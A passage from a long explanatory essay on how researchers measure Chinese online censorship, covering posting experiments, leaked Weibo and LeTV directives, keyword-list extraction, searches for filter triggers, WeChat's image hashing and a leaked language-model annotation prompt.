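The experiment covered a few weeks in 2013 and would be much harder to repeat now. Some sites already required users to be in a particular place or have a local email address, so the team posted from the United States where possible and otherwise from the required part of China. They used only accounts registered as mainland Chinese because overseas accounts faced looser censorship.

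Since then China has tied accounts more closely to real people. The Cybersecurity Law already requires users to verify their real names, as Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation Article 19 notes in Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China's New Internet Law Raises Privacy Fears for 1 Billion Users* (2025). A regulation that took effect on 15 July 2025 added a state service that issues "internet codes" for proving one's identity online (Wang Qingyun, *New measure to ensure online safety*, 2025). Platforms also label posts by location. Weibo began labelling all posts and comments with the author's province, or country if abroad, in April 2022, and other platforms soon did the same, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*. If someone in the United States posted about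 a village protest in Fujian, the label would now show "United States".

To open two hundred accounts, researchers would therefore need many people in China willing to lend their identities to posts that the state wants removed. The police could trace each post to a named person. Even in 2013, King and colleagues kept some of their methods secret, and they thanked a dozen assistants by name but left "a large number of others" anonymous.

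Milder research has already led to account suspension. For *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), researchers tried to survey Weibo users about censorship. The Chinese survey platform they used shut the survey down after two days because of its politically sensitive questions. When one researcher shared a new version on Weibo, users filled the comments with complaints about censorship, and Weibo suspended the researcher's account.

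A posting experiment also affects people who never agreed to take part. Ordinary readers saw invented opinions, and censors spent time on them. A university ethics board approved the 2013 design, and King and colleagues added their own rule to disturb the system as little as possible. They kept the number of posts small, modelled them on opinions already in circulation, and closed their own forum to everyone outside the team. The rule is harder to apply to the support staff, who apparently thought they were advising a client.

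Publishing the results can do harm as well. MacKinnon replaced the names of the 15 blog hosts in her chart with letters, because the authorities might have punished the hosts that censored least. Without the names, her results were harder for others to check.

### Posting experiments since 2013

No later posting experiment on political censorship appears to have covered close to 100 sites. Researchers have run larger tests on single platforms, mostly in spaces where strangers would not see the messages.

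The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested private messages on WeChat by controlling both ends of the conversation. For *One App, Two Systems* (2016), its researchers used four accounts: two registered to mainland Chinese phone numbers, one to a Canadian number and one to an American one. They sent 26,821 keywords taken from the blocklists of other Chinese apps. To save time, they pasted many keywords into one message. If it failed to arrive, they split the list in half and tried again, which can isolate one forbidden word among 100 in about seven steps.

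In one-to-one chats in June 2016, WeChat blocked only "Falun Gong", in simplified and traditional characters, and by August it had stopped blocking that too. It blocked far more in group chats. Some words went through alone but were blocked in combination. For example, a message that mentioned a birthday on June 4, being a student and a book about democracy movements was not delivered. WeChat didn't tell the sender or the recipients that it had blocked a message. The filter applied only to accounts registered with mainland numbers, and it still applied when those accounts were used abroad.

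Because the researchers knew what they had sent, a missing message was clear evidence of a block. But they had taken their keyword list from other apps, so they could not find banned words that were not on it. They also did not randomly vary opinions or events, so they could not compare how criticism and protest were treated, as the 2013 experiment had.

Outside China, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent more than 107,000 comments through the automated moderation tool of Twitch, a live-streaming service. They were testing a company's hate speech rules, with no state involved. They used channels that only they could see, to avoid exposing anyone else to the abuse. Of the 43 large platforms they reviewed, only Twitch and Reddit allowed this and offered advanced moderation tools. Twitch still banned their bots repeatedly, and they had to create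 30 developer accounts. Some messages appeared in neither the chat nor the moderation log, and the researchers suspect that an earlier filter had caught them.

The planned experiment closest to the 2013 one in number of posts is on TikTok. In *Identifying Political Manipulation Behind TikTok's Algorithm*, Yu-Chang Chen and colleagues (2026) registered a plan to upload 1,300 videos from 200 phones between May and December 2026. They will upload each of 13 short texts about 100 times to make comparisons such as "Falun Gong" with "Tai Chi", or support for Taiwanese independence with opposition to it. They plan to embed the text so that TikTok's software can read it but viewers cannot. Their main measure is how many views each video gets in 12 hours, which could reveal whether TikTok hides videos without deleting them. The registration contains no results.

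## What removals reveal about motive

Posting experiments and counts of deleted posts both show that Chinese censors removed posts about protests far more often than other posts. To infer a motive from this pattern, a researcher has to argue that the platforms' removals reflect what the state wanted.

*China's Media Censorship* (Tai, 2014) describes the older of two competing accounts of the motive, state critique theory, which holds that censors aim to suppress dissent and criticism of the state, its policies or its leaders. King and colleagues instead proposed that censors aim to prevent collective action, because censors seemed no more likely to delete even vitriolic criticism than other posts. State critique theory predicts that censors will delete a post that calls a mayor a thief and mentions no gathering, while the collective action account predicts that they will leave it up. The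 predictions are reversed for a post that thanks the police for clearing a square of demonstrators.

To use removals as a test between them, a researcher has to assume three things:

- The platform removed the missing posts, and their authors did not.
- The platform removed them because the state wanted them gone.
- The researcher sorted the posts by the same features that the censors cared about.

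The 2013 posting experiment is good evidence that platforms removed the posts, since the researchers knew they had not deleted their own. Studies of other people's posts can't rule out that the writers deleted them out of fear. But a platform can also stop a post without anyone objecting to what it says. Filters held posts praising an anti-corruption policy, apparently because they contained the word "corruption". A single removal is therefore weak evidence of intent. An average over many posts is better evidence, as long as filtering mistakes don't fall mostly on one kind of post.

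### Invited and uninvited criticism

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, object to how King and colleagues sorted posts. Chinese authorities sometimes ask the public to comment on a policy, a practice known as consultation, and many of the critical posts in the 2013 data came from such consultations. The fact that censors left up criticism that officials had invited shows little about how they would treat uninvited criticism.

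Suppose users write 1,000 posts criticising policy, 800 of them in reply to a consultation. Censors delete 5 per cent of the replies (40 posts) and 30 per cent of the other critical posts (60 posts), or 10 per cent of all the criticism. If censors also delete 10 per cent of supportive posts, a researcher who doesn't separate the two kinds of criticism will conclude that criticism doesn't affect deletion, although censors are three times as likely to delete uninvited criticism as support.

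So the 2013 data support a weaker conclusion than the one King and colleagues drew from them. They suggest that censors tolerate criticism the state has asked for, but leave open whether censors tolerate other criticism.

Consultation might explain why censors left criticism of policy alone, but it can't explain why they deleted praise. Censors removed supportive posts about the arrest of Ai Weiwei and the other protest events as often as critical ones, which they would have no reason to do under state critique theory. Some of the criticism they tolerated also looks uninvited, such as the post about the mistresses of Yulin's officials, although a few examples don't show how censors treated such posts on average. The objection therefore weakens the collective action account's claim that censors suppress talk of protest from both sides much less than its claim that they let criticism stand.

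"Criticism" may also be too broad a category. *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) separates challenges to the Party's leading role from complaints about the government's performance, meaning its failures to provide public goods. In Shao's survey experiment, about 60 media professionals were inclined to block political challenges and tolerate complaints about performance. Content that combined the two was far more likely to be censored. The villager who says the county has not paid for his land is complaining about performance, but he also makes a political challenge if he adds that this is what happens when one party answers to nobody.

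The sample was small, at about 60 people, and they were judging cases in a survey with nothing at stake. But if platform censors think the same way, the tolerance that King and colleagues measured depends on how many of the critical posts of 2013 only complained about performance.

Other researchers have looked for signs of motive in the wording of deleted posts, and their results support different explanations. Arefi and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Post Deletion in Sina Weibo*, sorted posts into 14 subjects and found that sentiment (how positive or negative a post sounds) was the only predictor of deletion that held across them. Ng, Feldman and Peng (2020), in *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship*, trained a program to predict deletion from a post's language and thought their results fitted the collective action account. People who rated the posts for the study tended to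 judge the censored ones more likely to lead to action in real life.

Defenders of the collective action account can argue that negative wording is a poor measure of criticism. A post mourning bombing victims can be very negative without blaming the government. Sentiment could also be a proxy for the event a post discusses, since people write more angrily about riots than about the weather. Comparing posts on the same subject reduces this problem.

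The defender might also say that angry posts are the ones most likely to bring people onto the streets. But King and colleagues defined collective action potential by the event a post was about, regardless of what its author wrote. If anger can create that potential, then deleting angry critics fits both the collective action account and state critique theory, and we can no longer use removals to tell them apart.

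Censors may also leave criticism up for a reason neither account mentions. Qin, Stromberg and Wu conclude that the Chinese government weighs threats to its stability against the value of the information ordinary users provide. On this view, officials leave the farmland complaint online partly to learn which county is cheating its villagers. But a state that thought complaints were harmless would leave up many of the same posts.

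### Companies with interests of their own

In July 2026, Tencent's QQ Space apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the Party's 105th anniversary, for "suspected violation of national policies and regulations". The *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC), describes the case. The state can hardly have wanted its own propaganda removed, so a platform's decisions can differ from what the state wants.

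Some of the best evidence on how often they do comes from inside Weibo. A former employee of its censorship department gave the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group, logs he had collected so that people could study them. According to CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016), each log is usually a couple of pages long and contains the orders for one shift, either ten hours by day or fourteen by night. The employee said the logs include most of the department's internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014, according to *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*, published by China Digital Times, an independent site that collects and translates censored Chinese material. Sina, Weibo's parent company, told CPJ that it does not verify unofficial documents.

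Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, annotated leaked documents from Weibo and found that the company disobeyed 16 per cent of the government's directives. It worried mainly about censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party (here the state) relies on another (the company) whose interests differ from its own. Miller also searched databases of hundreds of millions of Weibo posts for the censored material to measure how well the company's censors performed across a range of events.

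Some of the criticism that survives on Chinese platforms may be there because Sina didn't want to lose users, whereas King and colleagues took it as a sign of what the state is willing to tolerate. This matters for their 2013 study because a Sina blogging service supplied 59 per cent of its posts.

Disobedience on this scale could not explain the whole gap between the deletion rates for protest posts and critical policy posts. Censors deleted about 80 per cent of posts about protests. If the state had wanted critical policy posts treated the same way and Sina had ignored 16 per cent of the orders, censors would still have deleted about 67 per cent of those posts. They actually deleted about 10 per cent, and Sina would have had to ignore seven orders in eight to bring the rate down that far.

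The calculation is crude because one directive may cover ten posts and another a hundred thousand, and because Sina may have chosen to disobey on the subjects its users most liked to argue about. Companies also remove a great deal without a directive, guessing at what officials want. Still, the gap is so wide that commercial reluctance probably accounts for only part of it.

Weibo also decides which users to report to the government, and counts of deleted posts don't capture those decisions. In *Who Not What* (2021), Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller used leaked Weibo records and found that these reports depended more on who was posting than on what the post said. The company might report an influential user for a mild remark but not an obscure user for a much harsher one.

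If removals work in a similar way, researchers who sort posts by subject and opinion are missing the censor's main criterion. The posting experiment could not have detected this, because its accounts were all new. To test it, a researcher would have to publish the same text from well-known and unknown accounts, and few well-known people in China would volunteer. The finding still partly fits the collective action account, because King and colleagues counted an event as having collective action potential if it concerned people who had organised crowds before, a criterion that depends partly on who is involved.

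Businesses can influence the state's orders too. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes "economic censorship," in which state-owned enterprises or large private companies press the state to suppress bad news about them. A platform may therefore be following a genuine directive when the motive behind it is a company's wish to protect its reputation.

### Central and provincial censors

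Inferring intent from removals also assumes that the state has a single aim. Tai tested this assumption with 1,403 directives from the China Digital Times website, issued between March 2007 and April 2013. The directives came from more than thirty bodies. Central bodies issued 80 per cent of them, mostly the Central Propaganda Department, and provincial propaganda departments issued most of the rest.

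Tai sorted these directives into four groups. About 57 per cent banned coverage, 21 per cent told news outlets to follow the official line, 11 per cent told them not to report too much, and 11 per cent encouraged coverage. A study that counts only removals therefore misses over two-fifths of what these offices asked for. The share of bans fell from about 65 per cent in 2008 to 41 per cent in 2012, which Tai reads as a move towards steering the news. She warns against taking it as a sign of greater freedom.

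Central and local offices differed in what they wanted hidden:

| Share of each level's directives in Tai's data | Central | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Banned coverage | 55.8% | 63.9% |
| Encouraged coverage | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Concerned international affairs | 13.1% | 5.1% |
| Concerned separatist movements | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Concerned officials | 12.7% | 17.3% |
| Concerned livelihood issues, such as housing | 7.6% | 11.2% |
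| Concerned disasters and accidents | 10.2% | 13.7% |

Tai concludes that the central government protects the regime's stability, while provincial leaders hide local bad news that could hurt their chances of promotion. This news can be useful to the central government because it helps expose misconduct by local subordinates. A county government might therefore want the farmland post removed even if the central government would rather see it.

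This explanation fits the pattern, but others would also account for much of it. Provincial offices have little reason to issue orders about foreign affairs, so some of the difference in subjects may only reflect what each office is responsible for. Local censors may also ban more because a ban is safer. An official in Shanghai told Tai that his office preferred to suppress a report rather than tell the media how to cover it, because the Central Propaganda Department would blame the office if it got the politics wrong. The local sample is also small, with 277 directives, 43 per cent of them from Guangdong province.

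Tai also reports a wider gap for corruption, which made up 1.6 per cent of central directives and 5.8 per cent of local ones. Those figures would put corruption at about 2.4 per cent of the whole collection, but she gives 5.6 per cent elsewhere, so at least one of her three figures is probably wrong.

Even two central offices could want different things on the same day. On 23 July 2011, two trains collided near Wenzhou and killed more than forty people. The Central Propaganda Department told the media to use official casualty figures, to report more on blood donors and on taxi drivers who had taken the injured to hospital, and not to investigate the cause. The State Council Information Office, which oversaw online news, told websites to carry nothing except one recent update and said it would check on them in 30 minutes. Across the whole collection, 73 per cent of the Information Office's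 directives were bans, compared with 51 per cent of the Propaganda Department's. Tai thinks this is because online news spreads before officials have time to shape it. A researcher who studied only websites would have judged the state harsher than one who studied only newspapers.

The directives also bear on the dispute over collective action. Tai scored each one from 0 for a ban to 3 for encouragement and averaged the scores by subject, so a low average means that officials usually wanted silence. Protests and religion had the lowest average, at 0.30, followed by individuals, most of them critics of the regime, at 0.45, human rights at 0.50 and government misbehaviour at 0.79. Officials were therefore strictest about protests, as the collective action account predicts, but they were nearly as strict about dissidents. They were more lenient about government misbehaviour, which resembles the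 distinction Shao's media professionals drew between political challenges and complaints about performance.

One case favours the collective action account more clearly. During a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku islands, which China calls the Diaoyu, the Central Propaganda Department banned reports on Chinese citizens who were organising to defend the islands, even though these citizens agreed with their government. Tai attributes the ban to the risk that patriotic feeling could set off protests and force the government into a confrontation.

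### The LeTV directives

In June 2026, China Digital Times published 718 directives to LeTV, a Chinese video platform, running from 2 March 2017 to 10 March 2020. It also published an index and excerpts from representative directives. Radio Free Asia's *乐视流出档案披露中国网络审查细节* (2026; roughly, "Leaked LeTV archive reveals details of Chinese internet censorship") summarises the index and excerpts.

Tai's directives mostly told editors what to print, while those sent to LeTV told the platform what to remove and how to report back. Regulators wanted separate totals for material LeTV deleted after publication and material it filtered out beforehand. Outsiders who count published posts see only the deletions. A completed report would give both totals, though LeTV would have had reason to exaggerate its efforts.

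Some directives also asked for samples, screenshots and details of the people who had posted the material. A former platform employee told Radio Free Asia that these requests show that censors delete posts and also record who speaks, how a post spreads and how large the discussion becomes. This fits Gallagher and Miller's finding that the authorities care a good deal about who is posting.

The categories in the directives are especially useful because officials wrote them. The headings on Xi Jinping included information about him and his relatives, discussion linking him to policy and senior appointments, and veiled references to him in posts about other news. Those on Tibet included illegal gatherings, but also rumours, separatism, material from foreign media and tools for getting past the Great Firewall. In an order of 1 January 2019, officials asked how many items LeTV had deleted and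 filtered for spreading such tools to people in Xinjiang.

Gatherings are on these lists, as the collective action account predicts, but so are many other topics. Veiled references to Xi are harder to explain this way, because people usually make them to mock or criticise him and they need not mention any event. Other directives dealt with the actress Fan Bingbing's tax case, the Hong Kong protests, and Li Wenliang, the doctor who had warned colleagues about the coronavirus. Officials seem to have wanted control over whatever was drawing attention that month, whether or not it had much potential for protest.

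However, the directives don't show how LeTV treated critical and supportive material under each heading. An order to clean up discussion of a tax case might lead a nervous reviewer to delete every video that mentions it, even those that praise the tax office. The former employee said that platforms turn such orders into keywords, instructions for reviewers or special clean-up campaigns, and much of the selection happens at that stage.

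### What leaks leave out

Leaked directives show the state's wishes more directly than deleted posts do, because a researcher can read the order. But researchers see only the directives that someone chose to leak. Tai's collection depended on journalists who were fed up with a particular order or with censorship in general, and she expects that they passed on the strictest and least reasonable orders. Her figure of 57 per cent for bans may therefore be too high. Directives about subjects that attract national attention are also more likely to leak, so central offices are overrepresented relative to local ones.

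Some censorship happens without a directive. A journalist told Tai that local media sometimes suppressed news of local protests before the Central Propaganda Department had heard of them. This complicates the dispute about motive, because the missing directives would have concerned protests, the subject on which the two accounts disagree.

China Digital Times also warns that the wording it publishes may not be exact, because officials sometimes give directives orally. It adds that the date may be the date of the leak, and that an order may apply only to one region or industry. The number of directives it receives also varies. It received none in February 2018 and then a spike in March, which could reflect how busy the censors were or how many of its sources were willing to take a risk.

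The checks that keep out forgeries create another bias. China Digital Times compares directives with official media reports to confirm that outlets carried them out, so an order that everyone ignored would be hard to confirm and might never reach the collection. Researchers can't use such a collection to find out how often companies disobey. Miller could estimate disobedience because he had documents from inside the company.

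Archives from a single company, such as the Weibo logs and the LeTV directives, avoid some of these problems because whoever copies a long run of files isn't choosing them one at a time. But each archive describes only one firm. LeTV's orders concern video, and a text platform may have received different ones. A long run may also be incomplete. Radio Free Asia reports that more of the directives date from 2017 and 2019 than from other years, and the archive doesn't show whether officials issued fewer in 2018 or somebody saved fewer.

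The LeTV archive gives a rough idea of how much the older collections missed. It averages about 20 directives a month to one video company, while Tai's collection, which drew on sources across the country, averages about 19.

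## Automated filters, from keyword lists to language models

Before a program can carry out a directive to clean up discussion of a subject, someone must turn the directive into a rule the program can apply. Platforms can list forbidden words, store copies of forbidden pictures, train a classifier on examples, or describe the forbidden subjects to a language model in ordinary sentences. The method a filter uses strongly affects what outsiders can learn about it.

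### Keyword lists inside apps

A keyword filter needs only a list, which often includes combinations as well as single words. A combination applies only when all its parts appear somewhere in the message, so a filter can ban "Xi Jinping" together with "restore the monarchy" and allow either phrase alone. A single test shows only whether that message contains something on the list, and the result normally stays the same until someone edits the list.

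Some apps check messages on the user's own device, so they must carry or download the keyword list, and researchers can extract it. For Citizen Lab's *China Chats* (2013), researchers downloaded and decrypted the lists of two chat programs, TOM-Skype and Sina UC, for more than a year and a half.

Knockel, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, in *Every Rose Has Its Thorn*, did the same in 2015 for the live-video platforms YY, 9158, Sina Show and GuaGua, where people mostly watched karaoke and bought virtual roses for the singers. The researchers first tested whether the app or a remote server did the filtering. They sent a banned word, "falun", and a harmless near-copy, "galun", and compared the data leaving the computer. If both words left in the same way, the server was probably doing the blocking. They also cut the internet connection, since a warning that still appeared had to come from the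 app. Three other video platforms filtered on their servers, and the researchers left those for later work.

YY's app downloaded its lists from ordinary web addresses with hardly any disguise. Sina Show encrypted its list, but its app had to contain the key to read it, and the researchers found the key. Across the four platforms they recovered 17,547 different keywords.

An app's files can contain keywords that the app doesn't use. Sina Show sorted its downloaded keywords into numbered categories but used only one of them, which held 888 words. Apps also applied rules that didn't appear in any keyword list. If a chat message on 9158 contained six or more English letters, the app replaced all of them with asterisks, probably to stop people from posting web links.

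The companies' lists had little in common, with one exception. GuaGua's 58 keywords were a near-exact copy of a list from about 2004 built into Sina UC, with one word added. GuaGua's founders had worked on that software.

Knockel and colleagues argued that the contents of the lists contradicted King and colleagues' claim that censors allowed criticism. The lists included the names of protests, but also "Communist gangsters" and a nickname mocking Xi Jinping for his visit to the bun restaurant. These entries are good evidence that the companies wanted to keep such talk out of live chat, but weaker evidence about the blogs King and colleagues studied, where human censors read posts after publication and could tell an insult from a compliment. The lists also included "Communist Party" by itself, which would catch praise of the Party too.

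The researchers checked for new versions of the lists every hour between February and May 2015. On 23 April YY added the names of Chinese Christian songs, and a week later it removed them. Anyone who tested those names in May would have concluded that YY had never listed them.

YY's app filtered messages and, when a user tried to send a listed word, also reported the word, the whole message and the account numbers of the sender and recipient to a server. Researchers who test such an app by typing forbidden words therefore leave a record of themselves.

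### Finding a trigger on a remote server

Citizen Lab found that WeChat keeps its keyword rules on its own servers and checks each message in transit, so researchers can't extract a list from the app. When WeChat blocks a long message, they can find the words responsible by repeatedly halving it and resending the pieces, as in the 2016 tests of pasted keyword lists.

Suppose a 1,000-character text contains one banned term, the three characters for "Falun Gong", at positions 618 to 620. A researcher who doesn't know this sends the first half of the text, then a shorter opening if the filter blocks the first half or a longer one if it doesn't. Each test halves the range in which the term can end.

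| Test | Characters sent | Result | The term ends somewhere in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–500 | Delivered | 501–1,000 |
| 2 | 1–750 | Blocked | 501–750 |
| 3 | 1–625 | Blocked | 501–625 |
| 4 | 1–562 | Delivered | 563–625 |
| 5 | 1–593 | Delivered | 594–625 |
| 6 | 1–609 | Delivered | 610–625 |
| 7 | 1–617 | Delivered | 618–625 |
| 8 | 1–621 | Blocked | 618–621 |
| 9 | 1–619 | Delivered | 620–621 |
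| 10 | 1–620 | Blocked | 620 |

Ten tests are enough because ten halvings can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, positions. To find where the term starts, she sends character 620 alone, then 619–620, then 618–620. The server blocks only the last message, so the term starts at character 618. Removing one character at a time from the full text could have taken hundreds of messages.

Finding a combination of keywords takes longer. The first search finds whichever part comes last in the text. The researcher then attaches that part to the end of shorter and shorter openings and searches again for the other part. *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering* (Xiong and Knockel, 2019) introduced a search of this kind that needed about 35 messages per article on average, compared with about 343 for the earlier method.

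Reducing the number of test messages matters because servers can limit how quickly researchers send them. Knockel and Ruan (2021), in *Measuring QQMail's automated email censorship in China*, studied an email service run by Tencent, the owner of WeChat. Its server banned them for about a day if they sent messages too quickly, so they sent one every 30 seconds. At that speed, 343 messages take almost three hours and 35 take about 18 minutes.

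Their method also avoided most of the risk that posting experiments create for other people. They connected to QQMail's server as another email provider would and addressed their messages to a mailbox that did not exist. The server replied "Mail content denied" if the text was banned and said the mailbox was unavailable if the text was harmless. This let them test text without an account in China and without any user receiving a forbidden email.

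The test material consisted of Chinese-language tweets and keywords that researchers had recovered from other services. The server scanned only the first 102,400 bytes of a message, or roughly 34,000 Chinese characters. The search needs only about five more tests for a text of that length than for one of 1,000 characters, so sending very long messages is efficient.

In about five weeks they found 173 banned combinations, 35 of them about Xinjiang. Some of these were criticisms of the government's treatment of Uyghurs, and others were insults to Uyghurs. Two combinations were insults to Tencent's founder. The test material included words about gambling, pornography and fraud, but none of the banned combinations was about these subjects. The 173 are a minimum, because the method can find only combinations that appear in the test material.

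### Phrases that switch a filter off

The search relies on the assumption that adding words to a blocked message never gets it delivered, which turned out to be false on QQMail. Many banned combinations had exempting phrases, and a message containing one of these phrases was delivered. Knockel and Ruan found 43 such phrases, up to 38 of which applied to a single combination. Some were addresses of link-shortening services. Others were themselves politically sensitive, such as "Falun Gong" in traditional characters.

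Exemptions can make the search return the wrong words. Suppose a message contains two banned combinations, and a phrase in it exempts one of them. If the search removes that phrase partway through, the exempted combination starts to trigger the filter, and the final result mixes words from both combinations. Knockel and Ruan solved this by rerunning the search on its own output until the output stopped changing.

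The researchers couldn't explain why the exemptions existed. They considered whether QQMail ran a spam filter alongside its censorship filter, with a match in one stopping the other from working, but this wouldn't explain why different combinations had different exemptions. QQMail also stopped censoring emails from any address that the user had written to before, which makes sense for a spam filter but is odd for political censorship. The exemptions make a single negative test less informative, since a delivered message may contain both a banned combination and an exemption.

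### Matching pictures

A program must read the text in a picture before it can check for banned words. It can recognise a banned picture without text only if it has a copy to compare with. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This* (2018) found WeChat doing both on Moments, a feed that a user's contacts can see. The researchers posted each picture from a foreign account and looked for it a minute later from an account registered in mainland China.

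The comparison could match a banned picture despite some changes, but it did not recognize what pictures showed. So a new photograph of the same subject could get through until someone added it to the list.

When WeChat removed a picture, the result alone didn't show which method had caught it. The researchers worked this out by changing one feature at a time. Text-recognition programs usually convert a picture to shades of grey before reading it, and a common formula for this is

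grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

They wrote banned phrases in bright colours on grey backgrounds that matched the text exactly under this formula. A person could read the words easily, but the conversion made them indistinguishable from the background. All 150 pictures in the main test stayed up. In an earlier test, two other formulas failed for most colours. The researchers identified the conversion step in WeChat's software only by observing which pictures stayed up and which disappeared.

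WeChat's methods for analysing pictures were too slow for live chat. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) found that WeChat instead filtered chat pictures by their hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Any change to the file, even an invisible one, produces a different hash. WeChat delivered a picture whose hash it did not recognise, then analysed it in the background. If the picture was banned, WeChat added its hash to an index and blocked the same file when anyone sent it again.

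The researchers confirmed that WeChat used MD5, an old hash method with a known flaw that makes it possible to build two different files with the same hash. They built such a pair from a picture of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in 2017, and the Citizen Lab logo. After they sent the picture of Liu, WeChat blocked the logo.

A single test of this system is misleading, because every new file passes the first time. Citizen Lab made this mistake after Liu's death. It reported that WeChat blocked fewer pictures in group chats than on Moments, but it had sent many of the pictures only once. When it retested 111 banned pictures properly, WeChat blocked 109 in group chat, 109 on Moments and 36 in one-to-one chat. The tests also changed the system, since sending a banned picture added its hash to the index.

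### Classifiers that weigh a whole post

A classifier needs a large set of posts that someone has labelled as forbidden or allowed, rather than a list of forbidden words. It learns from these posts how much weight to give each feature. Labelled examples can be hard to get. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, points out that people who fear punishment write fewer forbidden posts, or write them in coded language, which leaves less material to learn from.

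Companies can also buy ready-made classifiers. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, describes moderation services that Baidu and Tencent sell to smaller firms. Baidu's service screens text, images, audio and video, and uses probability thresholds to decide whether to block an item, limit how many people see it or send it to a human reviewer. Tencent's system also gives users risk scores based on their behaviour, so the same words might be allowed or blocked depending on which account posts them.

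Most of this information comes from companies describing products they want to sell. Ryan and colleagues list Baidu's main categories as pornography, "prohibited content", advertising abuse and disgusting images. Only "prohibited content" is broad enough to include politics, so the list is little help in determining how the service treats a political post.

The halving search fails against a classifier. Suppose a simple classifier gives three points each to the phrases "took our land", "without paying", "meet on Friday" and "outside the county offices" in the farmland post, and blocks any post that scores more than 10. It blocks the whole post, which scores 12, but each half scores only 6 and gets through.

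Testing longer and longer openings gives a false answer. The first three phrases score 9 and pass, the fourth raises the total to 12, and the search identifies "outside the county offices" as the trigger. If the villager had written the same phrases in reverse order, the search would have identified "took our land". In both cases, the search finds only the phrase that pushes the total over the threshold.

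The version of the search that looks for combinations would return all four phrases, but the classifier has no list of banned combinations to find. It can subtract points as well as add them. If praise for the county's Party secretary is worth minus three, a post with all four phrases and the praise scores 9 and appears. In most modern classifiers, the effect of a word also depends on the words around it, so cutting a post in half changes the effect of the words that remain.

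Knockel and Ruan tested whether QQMail worked this way, since its exempting phrases might have been a sign of a program weighing the whole message. For five days they sent banned combinations together with their exemptions and a random mixture of other sensitive words. A program that added up the sensitivity of everything in the email should have blocked some of these messages even when no single combination would have triggered a block. Every block they found came from a combination that QQMail also blocked when they sent it alone, so QQMail was apparently still using fixed rules in 2021.

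Some platforms seem to have gone further with images. In June 2025 Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported on more than 230 pages of censorship instructions that industry insiders had leaked to it. Chinese social media platforms had written them for companies that manage the accounts of online performers and other creators. *Leaked files reveal China is using AI to erase history of Tiananmen* (Xiao, 2025) describes a 2022 training manual for censors at Douyin. The manual warned that an algorithm could flag any picture resembling the man who stood in front of a line of tanks in 1989, even "one banana and four apples in a line".

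WeChat's 2018 filter, which compared images with stored pictures, could hardly have caught the fruit, because the fruit shares only an arrangement with the photograph. The manual describes what the software was supposed to catch, but nobody has published a test of how often it did. Liu Lipeng, a former Weibo censor, told the ABC that human reviewers were looking for objects lined up like tanks before they had AI to help them.

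In September 2026 Xinhua reported, citing the Cyberspace Administration, that ten major platforms including Douyin, Weibo and Tencent had strengthened "multimodal" detection, meaning software that handles text, pictures and sound together. They had also expanded their databases of manipulated faces, cloned voices and known violations. Officials in Beijing had told platforms to get better at catching new variants of banned material. The report concerns the campaign against AI misuse and doesn't mention political speech, though the same tools could also be used to censor it.

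### Language models with written instructions

A language model can sort posts into categories it was not specifically trained on, provided someone describes the categories in writing. The operator needs a capable model, instructions and enough computing power to run the model on every post. The operator can change the rules by editing the instructions, whereas a classifier might need a new set of labelled examples.

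The best public evidence that someone in China has used language models this way is a collection of files that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found on an unsecured server. The collection held about 133,000 items and 300 gigabytes of data, according to Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators. *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), by the research group China Media Project, is the fullest published analysis, but it covers only a small part of the files.

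Every article in the collection came with the same instruction for the model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management", read the whole article and assign it to one of 38 categories. The categories ranged from sport and culture to politics, and the instruction gave the highest priority to military affairs, social developments and current political affairs. The only example in the 38 category descriptions was Taiwan's political situation, under current political affairs. When the China Media Project pasted the instruction and an article into Baidu's chatbot, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software could read.

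The articles dated from roughly February to December 2024. The social category covered "social problems, livelihood contradictions, emergencies" and would certainly have included the farmland post. Examples in the files included a doctor jailed for fraudulent diagnoses and advice for families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge.

The instruction sorted articles by subject, regardless of the opinions they expressed. The military category included a since-deleted article that called the region around North Korea a powder keg, and a cheerful bulletin about Indian and Chinese soldiers on their shared border. King and colleagues thought that human censors also judged posts by the event they were about. But the instruction's high-priority subjects were much broader than protests and crowds.

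Nobody has established who owned the files. The China Media Project links the server to Baidu but says it could not confirm that the company was the source of the data, and it doesn't know whether Baidu or a regulator drew up the categories. Global Voices also describes the exact origin as unknown. Parts of the China Media Project's article still refer to the collection as Baidu's, which is more than the evidence supports.

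The purpose is almost as uncertain. According to the instruction, the results would help filter information for "public opinion monitoring services". These are an established business in China, where firms track online discussion and report on it to clients. The China Media Project cites a 2013 newspaper report that 57 per cent of the clients were local governments, and companies also buy the services. A system that alerts a county government to an angry article is useful for censorship, but the files don't show that anyone deleted an article because of the category it received.

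The word "annotator" suggests another use for the language model. Annotation means labelling examples, which developers use to train classifiers. The model may have labelled examples to train a smaller, cheaper program, in which case it might never have judged a live post.

If a platform did use such a model to screen posts, a single test would show only how it treated one text under one version of the instructions. Testing would be especially difficult when the objection is to what a text implies, as with the question about Chiang Kai-shek and Mao that Chen, the reviewer whom Wang interviewed, had to delete. A model told to flag suggestions of killing national leaders could plausibly catch that question, but cutting the sentence in half would destroy its meaning without isolating a forbidden word. Some models also give different answers to the same text on different occasions, so a tester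 would have to send each version several times.

### What people still decide

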